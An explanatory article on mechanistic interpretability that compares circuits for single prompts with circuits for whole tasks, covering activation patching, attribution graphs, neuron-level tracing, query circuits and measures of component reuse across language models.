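# Per-Prompt Circuits and Their Union: How Many Components a Language Model Behaviour Needs

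## What is the difference between a circuit for one prompt and a circuit for a whole task?

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components that accounts for most of one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers study the inside of a trained network to work out the procedure that turns its inputs into outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

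A circuit for one prompt is the set of components that produce a language model's continuation of that text. A circuit for a whole task is one set of components that has to serve for every prompt posing the same kind of problem. Researchers often draw conclusions about one from the other without saying so, which is safe only if the model uses much the same components for every prompt in the task.

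### Components and the residual stream

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Every component computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

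vector after the layer = vector before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that all the layers share. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

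Since components only add to the sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still there when layer 9 takes its input, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Any component can therefore affect any later one, and the model forms a graph. An edge carries one component's output into a later component's input. In the coarsest version, the nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model often studied because it is small, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. In finer versions, the nodes can be neurons or learned features. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP block, and its activation is the number the model computes there on a given input. A learned feature is a recurring pattern of activations that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the model.

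"Component" can mean any of these units, and the choice greatly changes the counts. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit of 200 components would be most of the smallest model if the components are heads and MLP blocks, but less than a thousandth of it if they are neurons.

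### Finding the components behind one answer

The basic tool is activation patching, which compares two nearly identical prompts. In an example from *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, so it should continue with "John". Nanda measures the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

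Activation patching needs three runs of the model. A researcher first runs the clean prompt and stores all the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt to get a baseline. In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value and lets the run continue. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a single head raises it from −3 to −1, that patch has restored a third of the difference between the two prompts. Repeating the third run for every component shows how much patching each one moves the output towards the clean result.

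The result shows only which components mattered for the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a name at the end, so components that deal with English or with the need for a name behave the same way in both runs and drop out of the result. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress how much the choice of the second prompt affects what a researcher finds. Replacing all three names with new ones reveals far more of the components involved than changing only which name is repeated. Even the circuit for a single prompt therefore depends on which prompt it is compared with.

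The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can disagree, using two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third works only when both A and B do, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If the third works when at least one of them does, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one has no effect.

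Ablation, a blunter method than patching, removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice but somewhat arbitrary, because later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Using the average keeps that constant and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

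Patching every component separately takes one run each. That is fine for 156 heads and blocks and hopeless for 300,000 neurons. Nanda therefore proposed a shortcut that treats the model as if it responded in a straight line to small changes:

attribution score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every component. If a neuron has activation 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect of patching it is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Scoring every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that this reduces computation roughly 30,000-fold when scoring each head at each token.

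This linear approximation loses accuracy because models are nonlinear. Nanda found it decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Two refinements recur in later papers. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, and RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays constant from layer to layer.

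Scores only rank components. To check that the top of the ranking really is a circuit, researchers ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define this faithfulness as

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, M the full model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with all components ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8. It can rise above 1, since a circuit may leave out components that push against the right answer.

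Researchers usually average m over a set of prompts before taking the ratio. That is a serious weakness for this question, because a circuit that works perfectly on nine prompts and fails completely on the tenth can have the same faithfulness, 0.9, as one that is slightly too weak on all ten.

### How people came to speak of "the" circuit

The John and Mary sentences are examples of indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must predict which of two names in a sentence is not the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this task to give what was then the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model. The researchers generated sentences by filling 15 fixed templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of these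 sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

Working backwards from the logits revealed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The proposed explanation of these heads is a short algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. One class of heads marks the duplicate, another steers attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. With all other heads ablated, the average logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. The 26 heads are 18% of all the heads in the model, but each matters only at particular token positions, so the circuit contains only 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

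Wang and colleagues acknowledged several limitations. They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the count of 26 includes heads but not the neurons the task needs. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. They also searched for weaknesses in the circuit and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference.

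The result still became the standard example. Researchers now write of "the IOI circuit", and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that using the singular assumes one stable circuit for each pair of model and task. The procedure favours that assumption, because Wang and colleagues judged each head by its effect on a logit difference averaged over many random sentences, and a head that is vital in one sentence out of fifty barely changes that average. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI sentences one at a time and found several clusters of circuits where the earlier work had reported one circuit.

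### Counting components over many prompts

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write into their definition of a circuit that its nodes and edges may depend on the input. Taking that seriously calls for some bookkeeping. Let there be n prompts of one task, and let C_i be the per-prompt circuit of prompt i. Li and Subramani obtain C_i by scoring every component on that prompt alone and keeping a fixed top percentage. Other researchers keep whatever exceeds a threshold. Five quantities then describe the collection:

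- The mean size s is the average number of components in a per-prompt circuit.
- The inclusion frequency p_c of a component c is the share of prompts whose circuit contains c.
- The union is the set of all components that appear in at least one C_i.
- The consensus circuit at threshold P is the set of components with p_c of at least P.
- Reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that lies inside the consensus circuit.

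A toy model with six components and three prompts is enough to keep them apart.

| Component | In C_1 | In C_2 | In C_3 | p_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| C | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |
| E | no | no | yes | 1/3 |
| F | no | no | no | 0 |

Each prompt depends on three components, so s is 3. The inclusion frequencies always add up to s. The union has five members, everything but F. The consensus circuit is A, B and D at P = 50%, and only A at P = 100%. Reuse at the 50% threshold is 2/3 for the first prompt, 3/3 for the second and 2/3 for the third, an average of 78%.

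One, three and five are all defensible sizes for this task's circuit, and they differ in what they leave out. The consensus circuit at 50% is the same size as a per-prompt circuit, but it lacks one component that the first prompt depends on and another that the third depends on. The union includes every component but doesn't distinguish those that appeared once from those that appeared every time. Published task circuits are usually built differently. Arora and colleagues, for instance, average the attribution scores over a training set of prompts and keep the components with the highest averages. Under that rule, component C could be chosen over B if its score on the first prompt were large enough, even though B appears twice as often.

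The union also depends on how many prompts are traced. Tracing the toy prompts in the order 1, 2, 3 gives unions of three, four and five components, while the order 1, 3, 2 gives three, five and five. Averaging over random draws of prompts removes the effect of order and gives the growth curve U(n), the expected size of the union after n prompts, which can be calculated from the inclusion frequencies alone.

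### How long is the explanation?

The length of an explanation of a whole task depends on how much the components overlap between prompts, which a researcher can't tell from a single prompt. Suppose every prompt depends on 200 neurons. If they are the same 200 each time, a list of 200 neurons covers the task, however many prompts there are. But if each new prompt adds 20 neurons that no earlier prompt used, the list passes 20,000 after a thousand prompts, and a usable explanation would also have to specify when each neuron matters.

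A long list of components can still have a short description, though. In *how to think about activation patching*, Nanda imagines a model that puts a capital letter after every full stop, using a separate neuron for each letter of the alphabet to boost words beginning with that letter. He asks whether that is one circuit or 26. Tracing one prompt would find a single neuron, and the union over enough text would contain all 26, but the rule can be stated in one line. If the 26 neurons followed unrelated rules instead, the union would be the same size but would take 26 lines to describe.

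Whether the union of a task's per-prompt circuits levels off as more prompts are traced directly affects the hope of fully reverse-engineering a model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to do this partly to anticipate safety problems in systems not yet built. If the union levels off, researchers can finish the list of components on a sample of prompts and expect it to hold for prompts they never traced. If it keeps growing, their account covers only the prompts they traced, and the next prompt may use components that nobody has examined.

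## How small is the circuit behind a single prompt?

Published circuits for a single prompt range from fewer than ten components to several thousand. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as a component and in their rule for when to stop adding more, so a reported size means little without that definition and rule. Four recent methods differ on both.

### Attribution graphs

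An attribution graph represents a language model's computation on one prompt as a network of learned features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks while keeping few features active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

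A transcoder is an imperfect copy. When it simply takes the place of the MLP blocks, the research model's most likely next token stays the same on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tailor the copy to the prompt they want to explain. They run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. They freeze these patterns, along with the scaling factors that the model applies before each layer, and add a correction for everything the transcoder got wrong. On this one prompt, the result gives exactly the same output as the original model. Each feature's input is now also a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, which gives every edge a simple weight:

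edge weight = activation of the source feature × fixed connection strength between source and target

At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt gives Haiku about 4,700 feature nodes, since the same feature at two tokens counts twice. The edges can run into the millions. To prune the graph, the researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs of each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² holds the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and the total is

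B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They rank the nodes by total influence on the output and keep them from the top down until they have 80% of it, then prune the edges by a similar rule. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report what happens at other settings:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
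|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for. The same prompt can have a circuit of 27 nodes or 236, depending on the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable without losing the important paths.

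Some of the computation is missing from the graph even before pruning. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. The graph represents this error with error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops there. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

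Freezing attention creates another gap, because the graphs then don't explain why heads attend to particular tokens. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why any head attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The graphs also contain only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. This suppression can decide the answer, but the graphs don't show it by default.

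Published diagrams are smaller still. In another acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the diagram merges them into one box. The researchers also leave out features they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those that mark an addition prompt as a maths problem. A diagram with a dozen boxes is therefore a simplified summary of the circuit, and its size shouldn't be used in any count of components.

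To test how well the graph matches the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with those the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they disturbed the tailored copy and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer.

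### Neurons above a threshold

Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons, so they have no error nodes and don't need to train a second network. They score neurons with RelP, the variant of attribution patching that keeps the total score constant from layer to layer. To keep it constant, they freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors, treat the nonlinear function inside each MLP block as a fixed multiplier, and halve the gradient wherever the block multiplies two signals together.

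The halving corrects a double count that would otherwise double the score of every path through an MLP block. Both signals grow in proportion to the block's input x, so their product behaves like x². The gradient of x² is 2x, and multiplying it by the input gives 2x², twice the true value.

The size of the circuit then depends on a threshold:

keep neuron v if RelP(v) ≥ τ × m

Here m is the sum of the five highest logits for the next token, and τ is 0.005. If those five logits add up to 100, a neuron must contribute at least 0.5 to be kept. The rule does not set how many neurons are kept.

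In the main example, Arora and colleagues gave the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about 459,000 neurons. The threshold left 257 of them, roughly one in 1,800. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand for their schematic, choosing neurons whose roles were clear from automatically written descriptions. The 23 fall into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

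To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's new answer. Changing any group except "states" altered the top prediction. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, as one would expect if it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but establishing that the 23, or even the 257, are enough to produce the answer would require ablating all the others.

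Two choices affect the count of 257. First, the researchers removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, and so seemed uninformative about the task. Removing them is sensible for a diagram but affects comparisons between prompts, since a neuron that appears in every circuit belongs in the consensus circuit and raises reuse. The second choice is the value of m. A neuron that raises the logits of all five leading candidates equally can pass the threshold, even though it would not change the difference between two of those logits. The Dallas circuit can therefore include neurons that help the model name any capital.

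The same paper also reports a circuit of similar size for a whole task rather than a single prompt. Arora and colleagues built a circuit for subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", "The parent is") from 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 new pairs. They tried many sizes, and at about 200 neurons the circuit came close to the full model's behaviour. They also found that a circuit built from the individual entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors needed about 100 times as many components as one built from the neurons inside the blocks.

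### Following attention upstream

Attribution graphs and RelP take the attention patterns as given. ACC++, Franco and colleagues' method, traces what produced those patterns. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it looks for the outputs of earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token.

Before the model turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, a head's score for a pair of tokens is

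score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d is the vector at the token that is attending, x_s is the vector at the token it attends to, and Ω is a matrix belonging to the head. A standard decomposition splits Ω into separate directions. Because x_d is itself the sum of all earlier outputs, the score breaks up into many small contributions, one for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. Franco and colleagues call these combinations candidate signals. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small there are about 7,500 of them, from 64 directions and 118 sources (108 heads, nine MLP blocks and the token's initial vector).

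ACC++ ranks the candidate signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It removes the top one, recalculates the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and the threshold is 0.1. If removing three signals lowers the weight to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.05, those three become edges in the circuit. The method does the same for the signals at the attended-to token and its competitors, then moves to the heads that wrote the signals, and continues upstream until none are left. The method needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

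The researchers compared the resulting graphs with those of their earlier method, ACC, on three tasks: IOI, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a range of years with a later year. These are some of the average sizes per prompt:

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
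| Pronoun | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

The models and tasks are the same in both columns, so the drop from 7,086 edges to 215 comes from the change in method alone. ACC selected components and directions separately, which included combinations that had no effect, and it replaced the attention calculation with a linear approximation. Gemma-2 2B seemed to need three times as many nodes for IOI as GPT-2 Small under the older method, but the two need almost the same number under the newer one.

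Gemma-2 2B has only 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a graph with 688 nodes must include the same head several times, once for each pair of tokens it connects. For the same reason, a graph with 85 nodes in GPT-2 Small may involve fewer than 85 of the model's 156 heads and blocks.

A set of signals whose removal breaks the attention is also different from a set that is enough to sustain it. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two components feeding a third, if either signal alone could sustain the attention, both enter the circuit because both must be removed to break it. If the attention needs both signals, removing one is enough to break it, so the other may never appear in the circuit.

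Franco and colleagues list further limits. They set the threshold with a rule of thumb that depends on the model and dataset, and they don't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so every path that reaches such a block ends there. ACC++ graphs are also circuits for where heads attend, since the stopping rule depends only on attention and not on the model's answer. Even so, ablating some of the signals on IOI often changed the model's performance measurably.

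### Searching for a circuit that works

The methods described so far set a threshold and accept whatever circuit size results. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) fix the number of components in advance and search for the circuit of that size that best reproduces the model's answer. Their components are edges between heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of these edges, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713.

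The obvious approach, scoring every edge on the one prompt with EAP-IG and keeping the highest-scoring edges, worked badly. On IOI, circuits of 1,000 edges (3% of the model) recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 Small's performance per sentence, while a single circuit of the same size scored over the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the method needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model, to do better than edges chosen at random.

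Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients on single prompts and the practice of scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how they work together. Averaging over many prompts removes some of the noise, since an edge that scores highly on one prompt by accident drops down the ranking.

Their solution, Best-of-N sampling, uses the noise. They take nine paraphrases of the prompt and score all the edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase. This gives ten rankings and therefore ten circuits of the chosen size. They run all ten on the original prompt and keep the one that comes closest to the full model. For IOI, the "paraphrases" are nine other sentences from the dataset, so the circuit they report for one sentence may come from scores computed on another.

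They also had to change the measure of faithfulness. The usual formula divides by the gap between the model's normal performance and its performance with the relevant information removed, and on a single question that gap can be tiny. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while a circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2.2, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the behaviour. The replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), is

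NDF(C) = 1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|, 1 )

where m(M) is the full model's score on the original prompt, m(C) the circuit's score on it, and m(M′) the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. In the example, the circuit misses by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12, so its NDF is 0. A perfect match gives 1, and overshooting costs as much as falling short.

On MMLU, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Scoring on the original prompt alone required 200,000 edges (52%) to reach the same NDF. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the total) reached 0.4.

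For the other tasks, Wu and Barez plot recovery for circuits of up to 2,000 edges (6% of GPT-2 Small) on IOI, 50,000 (13% of the Llama model) on addition and multiplication, and 300,000 (78%) on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Best-of-N did better on every task than both single-prompt scoring and averaging over the paraphrases.

Random circuits already score an NDF of 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice questions, so 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds. Choosing the best of ten circuits by NDF and then reporting that NDF also inflates the result, but a control experiment suggests that this effect is modest. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone can't explain 0.6 at 5,000 edges.

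The corrupted prompt matters more for the circuit's size. For multiple-choice questions, it keeps all four options and replaces only the question, with "Which is the most possible answer?" Edges outside the circuit take their values from the run on that prompt, so the circuit's size doesn't include the work of processing the options and preparing to answer with a letter. The 5,000 edges are those needed to relate the question to the options, and a full account of the answer would need more.

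### Measured and imposed sparsity

Researchers measure a circuit's sparsity when they set a standard for effect or faithfulness and count the components that result. They impose it when they choose the number or percentage of components beforehand. The 257 neurons of the Dallas circuit and the 85 nodes of ACC++ are measured, so another prompt could have given 50 or 500. The 5,000 edges of a query circuit and the fixed top percentage that Li and Subramani keep for each prompt are imposed, so those results show how well a circuit of that size works. Researchers can turn an imposed size into a measured one by trying many sizes and taking the smallest that reaches a given faithfulness, as the agreement experiment allows.

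The rules can give very different results. For example, in a hypothetical model with 450,000 neurons, 100 neurons might each contribute 0.6% of the output on some prompt, 400 might each contribute 0.1%, and the rest nothing.

| Rule | Neurons kept | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron contributes at least 0.5% | 100 | 60% |
| Together they contribute 80% | 300 | 80% |
| Top 1% of all neurons | 4,500 | 100% |

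The threshold on individual neurons, which is the kind used for the Dallas circuit, selects 100 neurons. It misses all 400 small contributors, which leaves 40% of the output unaccounted for. The threshold on the combined share, which resembles the pruning of attribution graphs, includes half of the small contributors. The top 1% contains all the neurons that matter and 4,000 that don't. A real scoring method would give those 4,000 slightly different scores through noise alone, and might select a different 4,000 on the next prompt. A stricter percentage can select too few neurons. The top 0.01% is 45 neurons, fewer than half of the strong contributors.

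If a researcher chooses a circuit's size, that size therefore can't be evidence that the model uses few components, because it would be the same whether the model used ten or ten thousand. A measured size can be evidence if the researcher also reports how much of the behaviour the circuit covers. The Dallas circuit has a reported size but no faithfulness score, and the query circuits' faithfulness was scored at a size someone chose.

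### Why one prompt needs so little

Even a well-measured circuit for one prompt can be small for the trivial reason that it only has to be right once. If a component raised the logit of "Austin" whatever the question, a circuit made of that component alone could be perfectly faithful on the Dallas prompt. It would also answer "Austin" for Chicago, but faithfulness measured on a single prompt doesn't count that error.

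A program that looks up capitals in a table of 50 states reads only one row to answer a question. Tracing that question finds one row, and the trace would be just as short if the table had a million rows. A program that worked out its answers by a general rule might also leave a short trace, so the length of the trace doesn't distinguish the two programs. Real models are unlikely to contain anything as crude as this table, but the same problem arises in milder forms.

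Frozen attention makes the circuit even more specific to its prompt. A model often adapts to its input by changing where each head attends, but an attribution graph treats those attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare their tailored copy of the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Such an approximation can be a straight line even when the function is very complicated, so its simplicity is little evidence that the function is simple. They describe their graphs as only "locally valid" and regard circuits that hold for all inputs as the eventual goal.

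A search for circuits that give the right output can also find some that succeed by luck, because there are so many possible sets of edges. Wu and Barez investigated this with a randomly chosen IOI sentence, comparing seven circuits of 500 edges each: one scored on the sentence itself, five on its paraphrases and one on the whole dataset. All seven had 66 edges in common. Seven random draws of 500 edges from 32,491 would almost never share even one, so the circuits are not arbitrary. But all seven come from the same scoring method applied to very similar sentences, so they would overlap to some extent even if the shared edges weren't responsible for the right output.

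The size of one circuit also puts only loose bounds on the size of the union. Arora and colleagues took the Dallas prompt from a set of 50 questions about state capitals. If each question's circuit had 257 neurons, the union could have between 257 and 12,850.

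## How many components do different prompts of one task share?

The size of a task's union depends on how much its per-prompt circuits overlap. Li and Subramani measured this overlap for six tasks in five models. They found that nearly all the larger components (attention heads and MLP blocks) in a typical per-prompt circuit also appear in most of the task's other circuits, but only about 4% of the neurons do. These figures assume a particular rule for combining circuits, and the common rules can give different results for the same component.

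### Union, consensus and average

Researchers build unions and consensus circuits from per-prompt circuits. With averaging, they rank components by their average scores over all the prompts, without first finding a circuit for each prompt.

Suppose a researcher traces 1,000 prompts and includes a component in a prompt's circuit if it changes the logit difference by at least 0.1 in either direction. Under the averaging rule, the researcher keeps components whose average effect is at least 0.025 in either direction.

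| Component | Effect on the logit difference | Average | In the union | In the consensus at 50% | Kept by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 on 20 prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.02 | yes | no | no |
| B | 0.03 on every prompt | 0.03 | no | no | yes |
| C | 0.5 on 600 prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | +1.0 on half the prompts, −1.0 on the other half | 0 | yes | yes | no |

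Component A adds 1.0 to the logit difference on 20 prompts, 2% of the total, and nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.02, so it ranks below B, which adds 0.03 on every prompt. If the average logit difference is 3.5 for the full model and 0.5 for the empty one, leaving out A lowers faithfulness on the usual test by only 0.02 / 3.0, or less than 1%, even though the logit difference falls by 1.0 on each of those 20 prompts.

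Averaging drops D because its positive and negative effects cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging would keep D but not A. B is not in any per-prompt circuit, so even the union of those circuits can lack a component that the average keeps.

Averaging is popular because errors in single-prompt scores also tend to cancel out. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, averages the scores over 500 pairs of inputs, ranks the components by the size of the average, and searches for the circuit size that reaches 85% faithfulness. It repeats the procedure on five random samples, in case the circuit changes with the sample.

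*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues against building one circuit per task by averaging over examples. If the examples rely on different mechanisms, the averaged circuit mixes them and may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use. The paper proposes grouping examples by their attribution scores and building a circuit for each group. This works only if similar scores indicate similar mechanisms, and someone still has to find out what the examples in each group have in common.

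Unions are rarer. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) approximated the circuit for two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45 by taking the union of the circuit for addition and subtraction and the circuit for multiplication and division. That union combined only two circuits, each already covering a whole task. A union of 1,000 per-prompt circuits is far more exposed to error, since one mistaken score on one prompt is enough to add a component. A single mistaken score can also remove a component from a consensus circuit with P at 100%.

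### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

All three rules start from a set of prompts, and the result may depend on which prompts are in it. Ameisen and colleagues tried to avoid this by reading the connections between features directly from the weights of their cross-layer transcoder, which are the same for every prompt. They call these connections global weights. The simplest kind is the virtual weight from a source feature s to a later feature t:

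V(s, t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes to the layers between s and t) · (vector that t reads)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large and positive when the two vectors point in similar directions. On any prompt, multiplying V by the activation of s gives the direct effect of s on t through the residual stream. In principle, a table of these weights would be a wiring diagram for the whole transcoder.

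In practice, interference makes the diagram hard to read. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and nearly every pair has some weight between them. Two features that never fire on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues listed the features most strongly connected to one that makes the 18-layer model name a game, and many of those features had no clear relation to games.

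One way to remove interference is to take into account how often the features are active together. Writing a(s) and a(t) for the two activations, the corrected weight is

V(s, t) × average of [a(s) × a(t)] / average of a(t)

where the averages run over a large body of text. If two features have a virtual weight of 2 but never fire together, the corrected weight is 0. If the virtual weight is 0.5 and the source has an activation of 4 whenever the target fires, the corrected weight is 2. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

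The researchers acknowledge that the correction has drawbacks. Some pairs with a tiny virtual weight rank near the top only because they are often active together. Inhibition disappears, because a feature that always silences another is never active at the same time as it. The weights also leave out everything attention carries between tokens. And the correction brings back the problem of component A. If the source in the last example fires on only 2% of the occasions when the target does, and the target always fires at the same strength, the corrected weight falls from 2 to 0.04, however important the connection is on those occasions.

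Restricting the diagram to a narrow task worked better. For the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 prompts. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections between them were interpretable. The restriction resembles a consensus rule with P at 0.1%, except that it uses activity instead of attribution, so the result again depends on the choice of prompts.

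### Reuse in five models

Li and Subramani use the consensus rule. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4.0 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. For each of six tasks they traced 1,000 prompts:

- Addition asks for sums of two-digit numbers, such as 47 + 63.
- Boolean Logic asks for the value of expressions such as "true and (false or true)".
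- IOI asks for the right name, as in the sentences about John and Mary.
- CopyColors is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt.
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

They scored every component on every prompt with both EAP-IG and RelP and kept the top K%, trying values of K from 1% to 30%. The scores are summed over token positions, so a neuron counts as the same neuron wherever in the prompt it acts. If C_i is the circuit of prompt i, n the number of prompts and S_P the consensus circuit at threshold P, then

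Reuse@P = (1/n) × Σ |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of components in a set. The main results are for K = 10% and P = 50%:

| Components | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
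| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

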